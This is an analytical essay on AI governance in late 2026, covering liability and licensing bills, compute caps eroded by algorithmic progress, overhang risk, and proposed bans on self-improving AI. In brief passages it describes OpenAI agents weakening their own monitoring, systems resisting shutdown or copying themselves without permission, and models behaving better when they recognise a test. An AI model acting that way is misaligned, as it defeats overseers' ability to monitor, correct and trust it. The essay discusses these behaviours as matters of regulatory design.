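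OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill that would reduce AI developers' liability. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would protect developers from lawsuits over very large harms if they hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Victims who could prove only ordinary carelessness would have a weaker claim than under the usual rule.

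Licensing tends to favour incumbents, because a safety case costs a small company a larger share of its budget. The lower tiers and the safe harbor for small systems would spare most start-ups this expense. But a start-up that wanted to compete at the frontier would need the same approvals as Google, and compulsory insurance would add to its costs. Without compulsory insurance, liability would deter the start-up less than a large company, because the start-up has little to lose.

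Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would face the hardest conditions. Aguirre wants no exemption for them, and thinks regulators should assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. National authorities would have to approve an RT-2 system wherever people could use it, which for a downloadable model means almost everywhere. An open-weight AGI could hardly meet the requirement for a permanent kill switch, because users could delete the switch from their own copies. The Future of Life Institute bill would make a developer strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by its released weights, or by models derived from them, for five years after release. A developer can't recall or repair weights that people have already downloaded, so many would probably stop releasing their strongest models. Outsiders would then lose a way to study AI and build on it without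 a large company's permission.

### Laws and bills in late 2026

Aguirre's plan would require the developer of a dangerous system to persuade a regulator that the system is safe. Current laws mostly let developers go ahead and require them to report what they are doing.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to Aguirre's plan, but it doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. Aguirre objects in Keep the Future Human that the Act exempts military AI, is hard to enforce against American companies, and doesn't prevent anyone from developing AGI. The Act also gives victims no general right to compensation. A separate EU directive makes companies liable for defective software, including AI, that they put on the market after December 9, 2026.

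California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report. Neither state requires a licence for a model or makes developers strictly liable.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would license evaluators instead of models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the rule covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the developer kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines a risk as acceptable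 if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. The project with a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar harm could therefore pass if its benefits were worth $20 billion. Aguirre's regulators would reject it, whatever its benefits, if 1% was above the authorised level of risk.

The *FRONTIER Act* would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Anyone who wilfully violated such an order could go to prison for up to ten years. But licensed evaluators would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, so a careless evaluator would risk little beyond its licence. LegiScan lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

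Anthropic circulated a weaker draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack, or a model that escaped its developer's control.

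Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises Anthropic's draft bill for letting evaluators certify themselves and for requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but the draft doesn't require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording that overrides state laws.

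Aguirre also wants judges to be able to stop dangerous systems, so the draft's use of courts isn't what separates it from his plan. The difference is in who has to prove what:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Before release | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's plan | Proposal | The developer needs approval for RT-2 and RT-3 | Regulators, by refusing a licence, or a judge |
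| EU AI Act | In force | The developer assesses and reduces risks | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer publishes a report | No new power |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | The developer publishes a report; the largest also need an evaluator | The Secretary of Commerce, on finding an imminent risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | Evaluators check the developer's models | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case |

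The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to requiring prior approval than any other federal bill except the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would require developers above a computation threshold to submit their models for government testing before release.

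Other federal proposals concern liability. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). In September senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). This standard would be fault-based, but the developer would have to provide the evidence.

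Some advocates want courts to treat AI models as products, as the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would do. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that since 1998 the leading guidance for American judges has treated design defects more like negligence, by weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, even though people often describe product liability as strict. A victim would probably have to show that the developer could have built a safer model, which is difficult when only the developer knows how it built the one it sold.

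Democrats, who take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, are preparing further bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

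## Whether a cap on computation still limits capability

Aguirre relies on the caps to prevent superintelligence. This can succeed only if capability depends on computation enough that limiting computation also limits capability. The plan still works if a well-designed small model beats a badly designed large one, as long as the best model anyone can train with 10^27 FLOP stays well short of superintelligence.

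### Computation as a first filter

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the only known way to make powerful general AI is to train deep neural networks with enormous amounts of computation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers' many techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, limiting that process also limits what developers can build on top of it.

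Computation is also convenient to regulate. The governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that it is easy to measure, developers can estimate it before training a model, and outsiders can check it. They accepted that it is an imperfect proxy for risk and thought regulators should use it as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

The argument that a compute threshold works as a filter supports the EU's threshold better than it supports Aguirre's cap. If the EU's threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has to evaluate it, but under Aguirre's cap the developer couldn't build it at all. The argument does help Aguirre with dangerous models below the cap, because his licensing scheme would still examine them.

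The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued the opposing case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her main evidence is that small models now often outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. She attributes such gains to cleaner training data, better training methods, and techniques that developers apply after the main training run or while the model is answering. A count of training operations does not reflect some of these improvements at all.

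The number of weights isn't the same as the amount of computation, though. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to:

- Llama-3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The smaller model had less than a twentieth as many weights as the larger one but used about a fifth as much computation. A fivefold reduction between two models released seven months apart is still large enough to worry anyone who wants a fixed cap.

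Hooker also argues that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can show that a particular threshold is the right one. She would replace fixed thresholds with one set at a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine computation with other measures in an index of risk. Her approach might work well for deciding which models to examine, but a percentile-based threshold rises as the industry grows, so it couldn't serve as a cap.

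### How fast the cap loses its force

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g every year. After t years, a model trained with C operations matches one that would originally have taken

C × g^t

If g is 3, a model trained with just under 10^27 FLOP after three years could match one that needed 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP at the start. To keep capability constant, governments would have to divide the cap by three every year, or cut it by about 9% a month. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10^26 after one year, 1.1 × 10^26 after two and 3.7 × 10^25 after three.

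A common estimate is that the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance falls threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three figures that roughly agree. Epoch AI studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The 95% interval is wide, from 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

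The third figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They tracked how quickly the price of using open-weight models fell for a given level of performance, then divided by the fall in hardware prices, leaving a decline of about threefold a year. They chose these models because any company can host them, so competition should keep the price close to the cost. Their estimate concerns the operations needed to run a model rather than to train it, so it is more relevant to Aguirre's speed cap than to his cap on total computation.

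Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one of the highest figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of a capability index, the analysis tracks the least training computation any model had used to reach that level and measures how fast this minimum fell. The weighted average across levels is 60-fold a year, and the median is about 16-fold.

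The table applies these rates to a cap of 10^27. It also includes the 2.5-fold rate for image recognition that Aguirre cites.

| Yearly gain | Source of the estimate | What a model at the cap matches after three years, in FLOP | Cap needed after three years to hold capability still | Time until the cap must fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Image recognition, cited by Aguirre | 1.6 × 10^28 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 5.0 years |
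| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.7 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 6.4 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's higher figure | 10^30 | 10^24 | 2.0 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 4.1 × 10^30 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 2.2 × 10^32 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 1.1 years |

A cap of 10^25 would restrict anyone who could run about 1,000 H100s for four months, including many companies and some universities. In the bottom row, a single H100 could reach the cap in under two months. Such a rate seems unlikely to last three years.

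MIRI's figures are also for developers catching up with the leaders. These developers can copy methods that already work and train on the outputs of stronger models. Aguirre's accounting rules would count the computation used to train the stronger model, so part of the saving in computation wouldn't help a developer stay under the cap. If the cap kept stronger models from existing, developers couldn't copy their methods or train on their outputs at all. The lower estimates are therefore probably a better guide to how fast a working cap would erode, but the higher ones become more relevant if some models have already passed the cap.

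### Improvements that need scale

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its weights for each token, might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

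Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a 2025 paper which concluded that a handful of scale-dependent algorithms account for the vast majority of apparent progress in pretraining. If so, part of the threefold yearly gain depended on training runs getting bigger, and progress would slow once a cap stopped their growth. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago reports that the largest past advances also took a lot of computation to develop and validate.

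Both findings favour the cap, but perhaps not by much. Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their runs hardly changes in that time, so their figures would include little of this effect. He is writing about whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips, but the same reasoning applies to a cap. Aguirre's cap also limits the size of each run, not the number of runs. A company could test hundreds of new methods at just under 10^27 FLOP, with AI agents doing much of the work, and keep whatever it learned.

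### OpenAI's falling pretraining loss

Outsiders had to infer most of this from published models until November 2026, when Pachocki released OpenAI's own record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results. The average is called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect one would score zero.

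OpenAI tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines, which show log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose at a rate of 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

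The factor of seven is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises doubts about the data. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for that. The test sample is small, as OpenAI admits, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

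Even if the curve is accurate, it doesn't show how much of the fall came from better algorithms, because, as Raschka points out, OpenAI plotted loss against dates rather than training computation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the fall. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. It solved the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used chips it already had to train larger models in quick succession.

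If most of the fall came from larger runs, a cap of the kind Aguirre proposes would have prevented it. If it came from better algorithms, the erosion shown in the table is speeding up, and a cap that seemed likely to work for four years might work for only one or two. OpenAI's training totals would make it possible to work out how much each contributed, but OpenAI hasn't published them alongside the losses.

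Techkoll reports that neither METR's own capability index nor Epoch AI's sped up at the same time. It also reports that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, though the change was less clear. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. A model can get much better at this while its pretraining loss barely changes.

### Whether leading models have passed 10^27

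Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26, or half the cap. Epoch also estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

If the trend continued from Grok 4, the largest run passed 10^27 around December 2025. By December 2026 it would have reached

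5 × 10^26 × 5^(17/12) ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP

or between 3.6 and 6.3 × 10^27 at the ends of Epoch's interval.

The hardware for such a run exists. By the earlier estimate, SpaceX's Colossus 2 has roughly the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. At half speed, it could reach the cap in three weeks and perform about 4 × 10^27 operations in three months.

The leading models are probably over the threshold, though no published training total confirms it. The main reason for doubt is that the trend hasn't been smooth for every company. OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and a company having trouble with large runs may have done fewer. But Aguirre's rules count the computation used for synthetic data and teacher models, which would push many totals above the usual estimates.

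If governments adopted the cap now, they would have to ban models that people already use, exempt them, or choose a higher number. Keeping the cap at 10^27 FLOP would also allow more capable models than it would have when Aguirre proposed it, because algorithms have improved. If their efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 10^27 FLOP in December 2026 matches one that would have needed almost 7 × 10^27 FLOP when he published the essay 21 months earlier.

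### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress came from training done after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times, and training adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

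Aguirre's rules count the computation used for every attempt in reinforcement learning, so this kind of training isn't a loophole. But it can add more or less capability per operation than other kinds of training, and a developer near the cap could use its remaining operations on whichever kind added the most.

Models can also use more computation when they answer. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives its result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the time these models appeared. Several changes came in those months, including heavier reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so their effects are hard to separate. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training hasn't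 concentrated on conditions like these.

Aguirre's caps cover inference, but they are too high to restrain this kind of reasoning. A model with a trillion weights performs 2 × 10^18 operations when it generates a million tokens of reasoning, which is one five-hundred-millionth of the total cap. The speed cap would allow about fifty such chains of thought per second.

The speed cap also gets weaker as chips improve, because a model's speed depends partly on how fast the chip fetches weights from memory, which often takes longer than multiplying them. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much work by agents as a year before.

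Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, together with other measurements. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better algorithms wouldn't erode such a limit as they do a cap on computation, because an algorithm that lowers the loss brings the developer closer to the limit. But the loss depends on the test text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so it is hard to compare across companies. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. He favours shared measures, but a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

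### Scattered sites, cheaper chips and open weights

Training a large model usually requires very fast connections between chips, so Aguirre expects allow-lists to keep clusters small enough to control. Developers have been reducing that need. In DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups, the method matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

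Exchanging weights less often lets the groups use commercial internet links instead of special cables. A trillion weights take up about two terabytes. If a training step lasts ten seconds and the groups exchange all the weights at every step, each needs a link of 1.6 terabits a second. If they exchange them every 500 steps, 3.2 gigabits a second is enough.

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model across continents. The model had 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens of text, so the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the cap. Efficiency also tends to fall as the number of groups grows, so the result doesn't prove that a run of 10^27 FLOP would work the same way.

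Spreading a run over several sites makes it harder to detect but doesn't make it legal, since the cap applies to the total. Chips would need regular permission to run in groups of 1,000 H100s or more. A hundred groups just below that size could together reach the cap in about four months at full speed. But the developer would have to buy 100,000 chips for $3 billion or more, and the manufacturers would have a record of the sales.

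Cheaper hardware adds to the number of people who could attempt this. Aguirre cites a study which found that the cost of a given amount of computing performance falls about 30% a year. At that rate, $3 billion worth of chips would cost about $1 billion after three years. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, matching the capability of today's $3 billion cluster would take only about $38 million:

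$3 billion × 0.7^3 ÷ 3^3 ≈ $38 million

Open-weight models spread capability without any new training run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. Anyone can keep a copy of such a model and run it on far fewer chips than would need permission under Aguirre's scheme.

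If training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, their combined effect grows 15-fold a year and about doubles in three months. If the best open-weight model is three months behind the best closed one, a cap that allowed the first but excluded the second would have to fall within that factor of two. An estimate of the computation used in a single training run could be off by nearly as much.

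### The overhang

A cap that works may also create a danger for later. While it limits training runs to 10^27 FLOP, manufacturers keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms. This unused potential is called an overhang, and developers could use all of it at once if governments lifted the cap or the agreement collapsed. OpenAI made a related argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, suggesting that building AGI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff because less of a compute overhang would have built up.

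Suppose the cap holds for three years and is then lifted. Without it, the largest training run would have grown 125-fold, at a rate of fivefold a year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter would have grown 16-fold if it kept doubling every nine months. The first run after the cap could therefore be 16 to 125 times as large as the last one before it, depending on how many chips a developer used. By common estimates, GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much computation as GPT-3. Society had almost three years to adjust between those two models, but might have a few months to adjust to a similar jump after the cap ends.

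If gw's explanation of the loss data is right, OpenAI went through something like this in 2026. Its pretraining stalled for two years while its research and stock of chips kept growing, and its losses then fell several times faster than before. Lorica reports that Anthropic raises the same concern about a limit on pretraining, since AI companies could use the wait to find better ways to train.

Supporters of a cap can reply that the jump happens only if the limit disappears all at once. Aguirre wants governments to raise the cap only when developers have shown that larger systems are safe, and governments could raise it in small steps. Companies would have less reason to build giant training clusters that they weren't allowed to use, although they would still want chips for inference. If discovering the most important algorithms requires large experiments, researchers would find fewer of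 them under a cap.

These replies work well for a planned end to the cap. They are much weaker if the agreement breaks down, because that would probably happen during a confrontation between major powers, when nobody would want to raise the limit gradually. Whether the overhang makes a cap a bad idea then depends on what people do while it lasts. A larger jump afterwards might be worth accepting if they spent three years making progress on controlling AI, but not if they only waited.

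### Aguirre's own estimate

Aguirre concedes that better algorithms may force governments to tighten the caps, or may make the caps irrelevant. In a footnote on image recognition in Keep the Future Human, he says that if the computation needed for the most capable systems also fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, "a computation limit would not be a useful one for very long". The main estimates of this rate for language models are all higher.

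He still thinks the caps would provide valuable time. If governments lowered the limit threefold each year to keep up with better algorithms, it would reach 10^25 in about four years and begin to restrict ordinary companies and universities. After that, or sooner if algorithms improve faster, rules based on capability or risk would have to replace the caps.

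## Capping computation or banning dangerous properties

Instead of capping computation, governments could ban AI systems that improve themselves, copy themselves or resist shutdown, however little computation they use. Such a ban, unlike a cap, wouldn't weaken as algorithms improve. But legislators would have to define self-improvement and inspectors would have to recognise it, which is harder than measuring computation.

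### Why Aguirre leads with caps

Aguirre wants both to cap computation and to ban dangerous properties. He most wants to prohibit a runaway to superintelligence, which is a process rather than a quantity. He would enforce that prohibition mainly through a cap, because rival states need a limit that is as unambiguous as possible and that each can check. In Keep the Future Human he admits that limiting what complex, unpredictable software can do worldwide seems virtually impossible. Counting computation is much easier. American and Chinese inspectors might argue for years about whether a program was improving itself, but they could agree on how many chips it was using. A cap would also bind only a few large companies, and it would apply equally however they wrote their software.

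He calls a cap a "somewhat blunt tool". He doesn't expect it to prevent an AGI powerful enough to do serious harm unless governments set it quite low, so he also proposes liability and licensing.

Bans on properties appear in a footnote. Besides AI that replicates or tries to escape, Aguirre would forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously and ones that are deliberately deceptive and malicious. He doesn't define these systems or explain how anyone would detect them.

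*A Narrow Path*, the stricter plan from the campaign group ControlAI that Aguirre also endorses, relies much more on such bans. It would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems and those that can break out of their environment.

### How a cap affects a self-improving system

Aguirre's accounting rules restrict self-improvement more than they seem to. A model's total includes all the computation that led to it since a person last made a significant change. If one model designs and trains the next without such a change, the second model's total includes the first one's. If each generation takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the totals for successive models are 3, 6, 9 and 12 × 10^26, which puts the fourth generation over the cap. A laboratory where people made significant changes at each generation could build the same four models legally.

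This brake fails if each generation is cheap enough. Suppose each one makes algorithms three times as efficient and its successor needs only half as much computation to train. Each model then matches one that would have taken 1.5 times as much computation as its predecessor, and after ten steps the gain is 58-fold. Yet the total stays below

3 × 10^26 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 6 × 10^26 FLOP

Real systems probably couldn't sustain this, especially if the largest improvements need scale. Failed experiments would also add to the computation count. Still, a cap is weakest against rapid improvement through better software, the kind of runaway Aguirre fears most.

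### Design, ability and conduct

A ban on a property can apply to how developers design a system, to what the system can do, or to what it does. Companies don't usually set out to build a model that resists shutdown, for example, so a ban on designing one would restrict hardly anyone. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring were following routine instructions. A ban on the ability to resist shutdown would cover far too much, since an agent that can manage a company's servers can probably also stop someone from turning one off. A ban on actually blocking a shutdown command would be clear and affect few useful systems, but it would apply only after a system had misbehaved.

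Copying raises similar difficulties. Cloud companies start extra copies of a model when demand rises, and an agent with command-line access to its own weights can copy them. Legislators presumably want a narrower ban, such as one on systems copying themselves to other machines without their operators' permission. Testers can look for that behaviour on a sealed network, but a model that recognises the test may behave better there than elsewhere.

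### Limits on research as well as computation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

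They think a cap alone would fail because better algorithms would keep reducing the computation needed for dangerous AI, until ordinary consumer computers were enough. Sudden advances worry them more because these may come without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A method quite different from deep learning might need far less computation still.

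Governments would check compliance with the research ban through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only methods from an approved list. A new method in one of these runs would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

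Since the ban covers the research itself, nobody has to decide whether a person or a machine is doing it. But it also restricts human scientists, which the institute's researchers call controversial and normally a bad idea. They concede that authoritarian governments could abuse the powers to track researchers and monitor training.

The treaty depends on stopping early, because once a model can do much of the work of AI development, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new models. Scher and colleagues say this would require more invasive measures. Interviews with researchers would also reveal less if most of the researchers were copies of a model, though inspectors could read the copies' logs.

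### How the Future of Life Institute's demands changed

In March 2025, Aguirre briefly mentioned autonomous self-improvement in a footnote. Eighteen months later, he made stopping it one of his four demands of every government.

The institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The statement gave no computation threshold or method of enforcement.

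*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of a meeting in New Orleans that January, repeats that demand and adds a ban on "reckless architectures", meaning AI systems designed so that they can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed the declaration, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

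The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a survey of 1,004 likely American voters, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that 76% agreed with the ban on reckless architectures, and 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe, with 9% against. The survey is weak evidence for a ban on self-improvement, because one question covered all four designs, including AI control of nuclear weapons, which few people want. None of the results the institute highlights concerns a limit on computation.

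On September 24, 2026, Aguirre called for a halt to developing the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He also demanded licensing, liability, and excluding companies from a country's market if they couldn't meet basic safety requirements. Four days later, *We must pressure AI companies*, by the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel (2026), urged countries to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, until researchers learn how to make it safe.

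In November, Aguirre and Max Tegmark, the chair of the Future of Life Institute, signed a statement against Anthropic's work on self-improvement. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Aguirre said Anthropic should stop and should push for legislation that makes its competitors stop too. The institute quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in September that self-improvement should go ahead "very carefully, if at all".

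The institute's emphasis has clearly moved towards self-improvement, but these texts don't show that the institute or Aguirre has given up on computation caps. None of them proposes a cap or withdraws the idea, but most are short responses to the news, and caps were Aguirre's proposal rather than the institute's from the start. Brakel also wants countries to invest more in hardware verification to make a future deal between the United States and China possible, and a cap would need the same technology. The institute's model liability bill still uses training computation to decide which developers it covers.

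### How much AI research AI now does

The change in emphasis came after AI development sped up. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research.

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate was based on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

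These numbers give very different impressions of how close AI is to improving itself. The share of code is the highest because writing code is only part of research. People still choose many of the questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results. Suppose AI did a share s of the work in no time at all, while the rest went at its old pace. Research would then speed up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

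For the 26% that Claude led, that comes to 1.35. If most of the doubling METR found came from AI, AI alone raised the pace to at least 1.5 times what it was. This comparison is rough because the two estimates measure different things, but it suggests that AI speeds up research considerably through work that people still lead, and a ban on AI-led research would not restrict that work.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

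An agent that fails more than half of such tasks is a poor independent researcher. If a project consists of five tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, the agent finishes it about 2% of the time. But suppose a checker can tell when a task has failed and allows three attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of completing each task rises to 84%, and the chance of finishing the project to 42%:

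(1 − 0.54^3)^5 ≈ 0.42

In practice, an agent that fails once is likely to fail again for the same reason, so the gain would be smaller. Even so, the same model could be an assistant or something close to a researcher, depending on how a company uses it, which makes it hard to base a legal limit on the model alone.

A limit based on success rates would also need constant revision. If legislators had decided in March 2026 to ban any model that could complete half of these tasks, the limit would have been about twice OpenAI's success rate at the time. By October, OpenAI was four percentage points below it.

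### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed bans on superintelligence, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill in September 2026. Sanders had already tried to limit hardware with a March draft from his Senate office (2026), which would have stopped the construction of new AI data centres. The draft quoted the October 2025 statement on superintelligence in support.

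The new bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. The Act's definition is much broader than Aguirre's, which requires a superintelligence to far surpass the combined expertise of humans. The Act's definition also doesn't require autonomy, so it would cover an expert "oracle" that only answers questions, which Aguirre counts as a tool.

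The bill also bans "precursors" of superintelligence, meaning systems with any characteristic that "could lead to" it. The bill lists six such characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes the first as the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of the six, even inside the company that built it.

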